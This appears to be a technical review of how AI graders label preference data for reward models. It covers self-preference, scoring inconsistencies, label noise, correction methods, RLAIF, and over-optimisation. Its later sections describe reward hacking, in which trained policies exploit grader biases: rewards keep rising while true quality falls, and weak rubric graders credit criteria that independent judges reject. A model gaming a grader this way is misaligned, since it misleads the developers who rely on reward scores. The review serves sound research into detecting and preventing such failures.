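| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 places | 0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 places | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 places | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The last column is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all others, but the other graders also ranked them best. Raw scores can mislead as well. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other graders did but still ranked them more than two places higher, probably because it scored all answers harshly.

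Hiding the authors' names doesn't remove the bias, since the graders in this experiment saw no names. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The bias was also about the same without written criteria. However, *UDA* (2025) found that some earlier models rated their own answers lower than other graders did.

Ansari and colleagues can't say which graders were right, because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, instead used questions with known answers and looked at pairs in which only one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 96.6% of the time, so there is a lot of truth in the objection. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it in 86% of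 the maths pairs and 73% of the general-knowledge pairs.

These figures are compatible because the model was usually right. Suppose a grader's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it prefers its own answer in all 96 and in 86% of the other four. Its preference is then justified 96.5% of the time, even though it usually prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. Having the model reason before giving its verdict reduced this failure, but less for general knowledge than for maths.

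*Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) reports that a grader may also favour other models that learned from its output. If a developer trains a policy to imitate GPT-4's answers and then uses GPT-4 to grade it, the policy will have picked up some of GPT-4's style and possibly some of its factual errors. If the policy learned the date 1938 that way, GPT-4 is unlikely to mark it wrong. A grader from another model family that had no part in writing the training data should reduce this risk, though the grader and the policy may still have learned the same error elsewhere.

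### Conflicts between grades and choices

A grader may give one answer a higher grade but choose the other when it compares the two directly. Wang and colleagues tested this on answers to 580 questions. Llama 3.1 70B's grades conflicted with its choices in 23.3% of pairs, and GPT-4o's in 28.0%. These figures include pairs where the grader gave equal grades but still chose one answer, so some conflicts come from the coarse five-point scale and are not real contradictions.

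The researchers' method, TrustJudge, therefore asks for a score out of 100 and averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader gives each one. On a five-point scale, for example, if a grader gives a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the average is 4.4. If the other 40% goes to a 3, the average is 3.6. Ordinary grading would record a 4 both times. TrustJudge reduced the conflicts to 14.9% for Llama and 22.6% for GPT-4o.

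A grader's pairwise choices can also conflict. It may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, or it may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. When models compared sets of five answers, 15.2% of the sets contained such a conflict for Llama 3.1 70B and 24.3% for GPT-4o. Most of the conflicts involved ties, and Brocai and Becker found no cycles in their samples.

The pattern with ties need not be a mistake, because two differences may each be too small to affect a grader's verdict but large enough together to change it. The pattern is also partly a side effect of correcting for the order of the answers, since the standard procedure records a tie when swapping them changes the verdict.

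When the conflict involves ties, a developer who drops tied pairs keeps only "A over C" in the training list, and B gets no label. In a true cycle, each answer wins once and loses once, so the labels cancel out and the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when all three rewards are equal.

TrustJudge resolves most ties by adding the grader's probabilities over both orders of the answers. This reduced the share of sets with a conflict to 4.4% for Llama and 6.0% for GPT-4o. Accuracy improved less than consistency, with the share of choices that matched the human-checked ranking rising from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o.

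### Many rules in one prompt

Developers often ask a grader to check several things at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) tested whether this changes the verdict on each one. Six graders checked 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, either one rule at a time or all together.

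In one conversation, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 graded this as a violation of the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but reported no violation when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the grader, between 65% and 79% of the rules produced significantly different results in the two settings. Nearly all the changes were towards more lenient grades, apparently including those for the rule against factual and reasoning errors. A grader's overall verdict contradicted its separate verdicts in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

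Some of that increase may be due to chance, because one false alarm among the separate checks is enough to create a contradiction. If each check wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time, at least one of 57 would do so in 68% of conversations (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). Nobody established which verdicts were right, so the graders may have been too lenient with the full list or too strict with single rules. Liao and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which separate checks gave better results. This suggests that leniency with the full list is at least part of the problem.

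The researchers tried three remedies:

- **Prompts.** They required a verdict on every rule before the overall one. This made three graders more consistent and two less consistent.
- **Training.** They rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the full list agreed with its separate verdicts. Contradictions fell from 70.9% to 37.5% of new conversations.
- **Clearer rules.** A language model rewrote the rules to remove ambiguity. The better of two revised lists removed the contradiction in 21.4% of conversations and created one in 4.0%. Both lists added explicit priorities and exceptions.

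The last two remedies improve agreement but may not make the verdicts more accurate. A developer who wants wrong dates to count against an answer can more simply ask about factual accuracy in a separate prompt.

### Consistent verdicts for a false answer

Consistent grades can still be wrong. A grader that always preferred the longer answer would give the same verdict when the answers were swapped, and would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The grader in *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in several languages, kept more than 90% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. But when people had found made-up content in both answers, it still chose a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people.

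Suppose a grader gives answer A a lead of 1 on the log-odds scale for having the right date, which answer B gets wrong. The grader also wrote B, which is twice as long. If the extra length adds 0.8 to B's score and the familiar style adds 0.6, B leads by 0.4. If coming first adds another 0.3 to an answer's score, B leads by 0.7 when it comes first and by 0.1 when it comes second. The developer therefore gets a consistent label that ranks the false answer higher, and averaging the two orders doesn't change the result.

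Length bias and self-preference are the most dangerous of these effects for factual labels, because invented details make an answer longer, and a model that makes the same factual errors as the grader may also write in a similar style. Leniency with long lists of rules matters most when the developer accepts or rejects answers one at a time, because it can turn a failed accuracy check into a pass. Order effects favour false answers only if those answers tend to appear in the favoured position, which a developer can prevent by shuffling the order of each pair.

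## How label errors pass into the reward model

A reward model can learn the right preference from labels that are often wrong, because the damage depends less on the number of errors than on whether they follow a pattern. If a grader misses wrong dates at random, correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the false ones, and the reward model still learns the right preference, but more weakly. But a grader that misses wrong dates mainly in long, fluent answers teaches the reward model to score such answers highly.

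### Errors at random

Suppose that careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that chance then flips a share e of all labels. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and no flip occurred, or if the rater preferred B and a flip did occur. The probability of this is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.74. Label errors multiply the distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, here reducing it from 40 points to 24, but A keeps a majority of the labels as long as e is below one half. The table shows how this changes the reward gap that best fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry model.

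| Labels flipped | Labels that favour A | Reward gap | Labels needed for a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 × |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 × |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is for two answers of nearly equal quality. Flipping labels multiplies the difference between the answers by 1 − 2e, while the chance variation in the labels stays about the same, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect the difference. A developer who can produce large numbers of labels cheaply can therefore tolerate quite a lot of random errors.

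Label errors are less likely to cancel out when they concern individual facts. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so errors can cancel only across pairs that bear on the same question. Thousands of pairs bear on whether clear answers are better than muddled ones, but perhaps only one bears on the year Fleming discovered penicillin. If that label is wrong, the rest of the data may contain nothing to correct it.

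### Errors with a pattern

Suppose a grader that favours longer answers, as many do, labels 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is longer in 600 pairs, and the grader labels 95% of these correctly. In the other 400, the wrong answer is longer, and the grader labels only 40% correctly.

| Longer answer | Pairs | Correct labels | Reward lead of the correct answer |
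|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 600 | 570 | 2.94 |
| The wrong one | 400 | 160 | −0.41 |

Overall, 73% of the labels are right. If the same number of errors were spread at random across the pairs, a reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would score the correct answer 0.99 higher in each of the 1,000 pairs. With the errors in the table, it would score the wrong answer higher in 400 of them.

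The reward model does learn something about correctness here. If its reward is the sum of a bonus for being correct and a bonus for being longer, the two leads in the table imply a bonus of 1.27 for correctness and 1.67 for length. Because the length bonus is larger, a longer incorrect answer gets a higher reward than a shorter correct one.

Checking the reward model against more labels from the same grader would not reveal the problem, because a model that always picked the longer answer would match 81% of these labels and one that always picked the correct answer would match only 73%. Training on more labels of the same kind would reinforce the error.

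Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, prove for linear regression that a labeller's systematic errors can persist in the fitted model however many labels it is trained on. In their setting, the true value of an example depends on a single feature. The labeller labels half of the examples correctly and shifts the labels of the others by a small amount δ, up or down depending on an irrelevant feature. As the number of labels grows, the fitted model's weight on the irrelevant feature approaches δ/√(2π), or about 0.4δ, rather than zero. Further training on a small, fixed set of correct labels removes only part of this weight.

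### Flipping labels on purpose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how many random label errors a reward model tolerates. The test was prompted by an experiment on "choice blindness", in which 50 people compared chatbot answers and were sometimes then shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, which suggests that many human preferences are less settled than the labels imply.

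For the training experiment, Wu took 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu trained two reward models on these pairs, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy, in points | Pairs ranked differently than without flips |
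|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

As the formula predicts, the reward models mostly rank answers in the right order until the share of flipped labels gets close to one half, where accuracy drops to chance. The reward gaps shrink much sooner. According to curves that Wu fitted to the results, the average gap halves when 16% of labels are flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Under the formula, a reward model that matches the label frequencies exactly would reach this point at 25% or lower, so Gemma's rewards evidently followed those frequencies only loosely.

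The small fall in accuracy makes these errors hard to notice. Wu could reliably detect when 20% of the labels were flipped by comparing the reward model's choices with those of a model trained on the unflipped labels, but a developer with bad labels doesn't normally have such a model. Wu also describes a real scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

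Flipping labels also made the reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels contain no preference, yet longer answers tended to get higher rewards (rank correlation 0.39). The model can't have learned this from the labels, so a shortcut like this can evidently appear without a biased grader.

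In a further test, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, chosen by the size of the reward gap. Flipping the pairs with the largest gaps left most of the learned preference intact, while flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This is a problem for synthetic labels, because graders make most of their mistakes on close pairs. The result also conflicts with Brocai and Becker's argument that reversing a close pair hardly affects the fitted ranking.

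Wu explains the result by arguing that the reward model learns mostly from close pairs. This is true of correctly labelled pairs, whose effect on training shrinks as the reward gap grows. But a clear pair with a flipped label should also have a strong effect, because the reward model gets it badly wrong. The result appeared in both models, but I would not rely on it for other datasets until someone has explained it.

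### Wrong grades and wrong directions

Some labels also record how much better one answer is. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, where people graded each pair on seven levels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns from the data how large the reward gap should be for each grade, so developers don't have to set the gaps by hand. To test its robustness, the team moved a grade up or down one level with equal probability in one test and replaced it with a random grade in another. The table shows accuracy for a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

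| Grades altered | RewardBench, moved one level | RewardBench, random grade | RM-Bench, moved one level | RM-Bench, random grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

A random grade reverses a preference only three times in seven, because three of the seven possible grades favour the worse answer, three favour the better one and one is a tie. Replacing half of the grades therefore reverses about 21% of the preferences, and replacing three quarters reverses about 32%. These changes lowered RewardBench scores by 8.6 and 12.1 points, clearly more than Wu's models lost at similar rates. The tests differ, but the amount of data probably matters too. HelpSteer2 has about 8,700 training pairs, so random errors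 could cancel out far less than in HH-RLHF.

Moving every grade by one level did almost no harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call this "systematic" noise and conclude that their method absorbs systematic biases, but the name is misleading because the grades moved up and down equally often, regardless of what the answers were like. A move of one level also can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie. The experiment shows that a reward model doesn't need exact grades, but it doesn't test a grader that adds a level or two to every long answer, which would consistently reverse preferences in favor of longer answers.

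### Gemini relabels 155,577 human votes

Driss and colleagues work partly at Arena, which runs a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in 155,577 of these pairs, leaving out ties and longer conversations. They prompted it to judge the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, detail and, where it applied, creativity. Gemini's choice matched the human vote in 68.12% of cases.

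That figure is not an error rate, because Gemini must have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the voter. Each pair had a single vote from a user who may not have checked anything, and on MT-Bench two people agreed on only 81% of the pairs that neither called a tie.

The team then trained small reward models, with half a billion parameters, on three sets of labels: 45,000 human votes, 110,000 Gemini labels on other pairs, and both sets combined. They used more Gemini labels because synthetic labels are cheaper. The test set contained 547 human votes on difficult, specialised questions.

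The reward model trained on the 45,000 human votes performed best. Training on Gemini's 110,000 labels produced a poor reward model, and adding those labels to the human votes did not improve on the human votes alone.

One might conclude that Gemini's errors follow a harmful pattern, but random errors could produce similar results. Suppose that a Gemini label is just a human vote with a 32% chance of a flip. Its signal is then weaker by a factor s = 2 × 0.6812 − 1, or 0.36. If n_h human labels each count fully and n_g Gemini labels each count with weight w, the whole set is worth

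$$\frac{(n_h + w\,s\,n_g)^2}{n_h + w^2 n_g}$$

human labels for learning how people vote on close pairs. The best weight is w = s.

| Training labels | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|
| 45,000 human | 45,000 |
| 110,000 from Gemini | 14,000 |
| Both, counted equally | 46,000 |
| Both, with each Gemini label counting 0.36 | 59,000 |

This rough calculation agrees with the experiment that Gemini's labels alone are far less useful than the human votes. It predicts a small gain from pooling the two sets. Driss and colleagues found no gain, but a test on 547 pairs could easily miss one that small. The Gemini labels contain information, but counted at full weight they add nearly as much noise as signal. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of Gemini's disagreement is random and how much reflects a consistent preference, for example for longer answers.

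### Learning how much each label should count

Driss and colleagues did not use a single weight for all of Gemini's labels. They learned a separate weight for every training pair, with the help of a small set of trusted labels called the target set. For the Gemini experiment it held 3,000 human votes on the same kind of specialised question as the test set. The method works as follows:

1. Train the reward model for a while with every pair counting equally.
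2. Measure its loss on the target set.
3. Calculate, for each training pair, how that loss would have changed if the pair had counted slightly more.
4. Lower the weights of the pairs that made the loss worse, raise the weights of those that made it better, and continue training.

The method can ignore a label by reducing its weight to zero, but it cannot reverse the label because weights cannot be negative. After several complete training runs, Gemini's labels alone produced a reward model much closer to one trained on human votes. The mixture of human and Gemini labels now produced the best reward model.

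This result is encouraging for synthetic labels, but it concerns preferences rather than factual accuracy, because both the target set and the test set consisted of votes. If voters overlook a false date, a pair that rewards the false date may help to predict their votes, and the method will then raise that pair's weight.

Another of the team's experiments came closer to testing factual correctness. Its target and test sets contained mathematics, science and coding questions, with labels from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness. A reward model trained on all 155,577 human votes reached a loss of 0.663 on these pairs. Giving each answer a 50% chance every time would produce a loss of 0.693, so the model had learned very little from the votes about which technical answers are better. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. But every training label in this experiment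 came from a person, so nobody has yet shown that the weights can correct a language-model grader's factual errors.

The theoretical result supports this. In the linear regression example, choosing the subset of labels that does best on the trusted set removes the bias completely as the data grow, and four trusted examples are enough. This assumes a perfect search through every possible subset and a problem that reduces to two unknown numbers, whereas a reward model has millions. With too few trusted labels, the weights can also fit quirks of the target set. This happened with the full set of human votes and the specialised questions, where early updates improved results on new pairs and later ones worsened them.

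A developer with a few thousand trusted labels could also train on them. Driss and colleagues tested different ways of dividing these labels between setting the weights and training, again for the technical questions. Using 250 pairs to set the weights and training on the rest gave a lower loss than training on all the pairs, regardless of how many there were.

Driss and colleagues also compared their weights with older methods that score every training pair and throw out the worst. One of these, TracIn, did badly when it kept only a tenth of the human votes. The shorter answer was preferred in 81% of the pairs it kept, compared with 40% in the full set, and the loss rose to 1.74. They suspect that the reward model learned to prefer short answers, but did not test this directly. A filter meant to remove bad labels can thus create a new pattern in the remaining ones.

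Calculating the weights takes a lot of compute because it involves repeated training, but developers can do it once on a small reward model. Weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. A formula that predicts a pair's weight from its text gave similar results, so it can also weight new pairs. It probably recognises a type of question or style of answer more reliably than it does a single wrong digit.

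### Removing suspect labels and correcting for known error rates

Other methods look for bad labels within the dataset. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 6.1% of the GPT-4 labels in UltraFeedback, but 39.0% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 47.8% of those in SHP.

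These figures don't show that GPT-4's labels are more accurate. Cleanlab flags a label when it conflicts with what a model predicts from the rest of the data. A grader that always favours long answers produces predictable labels, so Cleanlab flags few of them. SelectiveRM, the paper's own method, has a similar weakness. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the worst-fitting labels, up to a fixed share of the total. This should remove isolated mistakes but keep consistent ones.

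Trusted labels are therefore hard to avoid. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use them to estimate how often the labels are wrong and then correct the loss. Their method is for labels on single answers, marked acceptable or unacceptable, and it estimates two error rates for each answer. The first, μ, is the chance that the label would be "unacceptable" if the answer were acceptable. The other, ν, is the chance of a false pass if it were not. If ℓ₁ is the ordinary loss for the label "acceptable" and ℓ₀ the loss for "unacceptable", the corrected losses are

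$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3. The corrected loss is 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀ for the label "acceptable" and 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁ for "unacceptable". A rejection rightly has more influence than an acceptance, because this grader is lenient. The grader rejects wrong answers 70% of the time and accepts them 30% of the time. Weighted by these rates, the two corrected losses average exactly ℓ₀, the loss for a correct label.

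The error rates are difficult to estimate. CleanRM trains a small network to predict them from a numerical representation of the question and answer. Training adjusts the predictions so that the corrected labels, taken together with the texts, resemble a small set of trusted labels as closely as possible.

The researchers tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the others, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means that the reward model did worse than predicting the average every time.

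| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate rate for each answer brings a large gain, especially on HelpSteer. This supports the view that we need to know more about a grader's labels than their overall accuracy. CleanRM's lead over competing methods is less certain, because several of them had a smaller average absolute error on each dataset, and one had less than half of CleanRM's error on HelpSteer.

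The flips were also simulated, and a real grader's errors may be harder to predict. CleanRM's network estimates error rates from a representation of the text. Answers A and B have nearly the same text, so the network would probably give them nearly the same error rates, even though a grader that misses the date is wrong only about B. Correcting the loss would then make the reward model rely less on all labels for such answers, without providing any information about which date is right. The formula also becomes unstable as μ + ν approaches 1, because the denominator approaches zero.

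### Sending pairs to people

The most direct way to reduce label errors is to replace some of the grader's labels with human ones. Miranda and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers send selected pairs of answers to people and have a model label the rest. How much this helps depends on how well developers can select the pairs that the grader would mislabel.

An obvious choice is to recheck the pairs on which the grader gives nearly equal grades or changes its verdict when the answers are swapped. This should catch many of the random errors, which are worth fixing if Wu's result on close pairs holds generally. It won't catch a long false answer that the grader rates clearly higher in both orders.

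Human labels can also help a developer find a pattern in the grader's errors. In the example with 1,000 pairs, suppose experts check 100 pairs chosen at random. They would correct only about 27 of the 270 wrong labels. But they would find that the grader was right in about 57 of 60 pairs where the correct answer was longer, and in only about 16 of 40 where the wrong answer was longer. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

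The grader chose the longer answer in 810 pairs, and 240 of those labels are wrong. The developer knows which answer the grader chose but not which one is correct, so experts would have to check all 810 pairs to find the errors. It would usually make more sense to change the grader, for example by giving it reference answers, and then check another sample.

### A reward model as the labeller

When building its Nemotron-4 models, NVIDIA switched from a prompted language model to a reward model trained on human labels for labelling the pairs used to train the policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this reward model, which was trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 examples. It predicts separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum combines them into one reward.

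When people score verbosity separately from helpfulness, the reward model is less likely to confuse the two. NVIDIA found that training on separate scores was better than training on pairs at distinguishing useful answers from merely long ones. Developers can also give correctness more weight when they add up the scores, which isn't possible when the training data contain only an overall preference.

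The next table compares the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench with that of two prompted models.

| Labeller | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning | Older preference datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 92.0 | 87.1 | 93.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1 | 80.6 | 92.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 84.7 | 70.4 | 84.9 | 72.6 |

The reward model's advantage is largest on the hard chat questions, where the wrong answer is often more attractive. It did worse than GPT-4o on the older preference datasets, which NVIDIA attributes to not having trained the reward model on them. The prompted models date from 2024, so a developer would have to repeat the comparison with today's graders before making the same change.

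The reward model's labels don't depend on the order of the answers, but its mistakes are consistent too. If the annotators of the 10,000 examples tended to overlook wrong dates in well-written answers, the reward model would probably tend to overlook them when labelling new pairs. Over 98% of NVIDIA's fine-tuning data, including the preference data, was synthetic.

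## Policies trained on these rewards

A reward model's mistakes matter only if they change what the policy writes. If the reward model overrates a kind of answer that the policy rarely produces, a short training run may do no harm, but a longer one may lead the policy to produce that kind of answer most of the time. How good synthetic rewards look therefore depends on how long researchers trained the policy. It also depends on whether they checked the facts in the policy's answers or only asked raters which answers they preferred.

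### Model labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) reported the best-known favourable result in their paper *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained small models from the PaLM 2 family to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful and harmless conversations. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 L, a much larger model. Human raters compared both with the starting policy, which had only learned to imitate example answers.

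| Human verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting policy's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting policy's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply is harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on model labels for 50% of summaries and 52% of helpful replies. Even when the labeller was the same size as the policy, the trained policy's summaries beat the starting policy's 68% of the time.

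Lee and colleagues also read some of the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The AI-label policy's summaries were sometimes less coherent. They didn't count these cases, so this is only weak evidence about factual errors. The AI labeller could also compare each summary with the original post, and none of the three tasks required it to know a fact such as the date of Fleming's discovery.

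### Labels or answers from a stronger model

The gain from model labels may come partly from using a stronger model than the one whose answers the policy first imitated. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many open models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then learned from labels by GPT-4, which is much stronger. They asked what would happen if the models simply imitated GPT-4 from the start.

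Two training methods used the same prompts, taken from real ChatGPT conversations. In the first, a model learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. In the second, the model learned to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model.

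Training on GPT-4's labels often raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

The test should have favoured the labels, because GPT-4 both wrote them and judged the results, using the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that labels can only rank the answers being compared. In their simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on error-free labels of its own answers improved the student, but it remained worse than a student that imitated the teacher.

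This explains only part of the result. In the real experiments, one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs therefore contained good answers, but the labels still added little. Which model was trained also mattered more than which model supplied the other answer. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% on pairs with its own answers and 68.5% on pairs with Llama 7B's, while Llama 7B reached 45.0% and 47.6%.

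The objection also applies to Lee and colleagues' main result, because their starting policy was trained on summaries by Reddit users, and training it on summaries by PaLM 2 L might have helped just as much. It applies less to their experiment with a labeller of the same size as the policy. Geng and colleagues' later work on delta learning also shows that labels can help, since training on pairs of answers from two weak models improved a stronger one. Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human labels, because people find it much harder to write a good answer than to choose one.

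### Over-optimisation

Training looks for answers with high rewards, whether or not they deserve them. The penalised objective from the start of this reference has an exact solution, which shows what this search does to a rare mistake:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy answers the penicillin question correctly 90% of the time, for a reward of 1, and gives an obviously wrong answer 9% of the time, for a reward of 0. The remaining 1% of the time, it writes a long, fluent answer with the wrong date, which the reward model overrates at 1.5.

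| β | Correct | Obviously wrong | Wrong but overrated | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 1% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 88% | under 1% | 12% | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 38% | under 1% | 62% | 1.31 |
| 0.05 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 1.50 |

Accuracy rises at first because training removes the obvious errors, then collapses as the policy gives the overrated answer more often. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the policy was steadily improving. A false-pass rate measured on the starting policy's answers would also give little warning, because only 1% of those answers were of the overrated kind.

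Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named this effect over-optimisation and measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Researchers also call it reward hacking. Measuring it with human raters would have taken a huge number of labels, so the team used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, trained a second reward model on those labels, and optimised answers against the second model while tracking the gold model's scores.

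The gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the curve for reinforcement learning is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance. At twice the peak distance, 61% of the best gain remains. A developer who trains slightly too long therefore loses little, but one who ignores the peak can lose everything.

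In this experiment the labels were right by definition, because the gold model set the standard. The second reward model still overrated some answers because it had learned from a limited number of examples. Better labels alone therefore can't prevent over-optimisation. More labels should help, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no clear law for how much they help.

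Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, with DPO and similar methods. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into three parts:

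$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

In this account, reward hacking is growth in the bias term. As with errors in labels, the noise largely averages out but the bias does not, so the policy can raise its score by writing more of the answers that the grader scores too highly.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly skip the reward model and have a grader score the policy's answers against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader judges the answer to meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this method at the data company Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions.

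Each subject had one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and one with a stronger grader, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel models. The last column comes from a separate comparison with the starting model, in which judges rated overall quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

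| Run | All criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 10.3% | from 39% to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong grader | 4.8% | 15–21% | −0.95 |
| Science, weak grader | 19.8% | from 63% to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong grader | 5.5% | 19–28% | −0.31 |

The share of rejected credits could have risen without the policy exploiting the grader any more often. Suppose the policy gains 15 criteria fairly and 10 wrongly early in training, then 5 fairly and 10 wrongly later. The share of wrong credits rises from 40% to 67%, although their number stays the same.

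With the weak grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. The medical policy's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in wrong credits under the weak medical grader.

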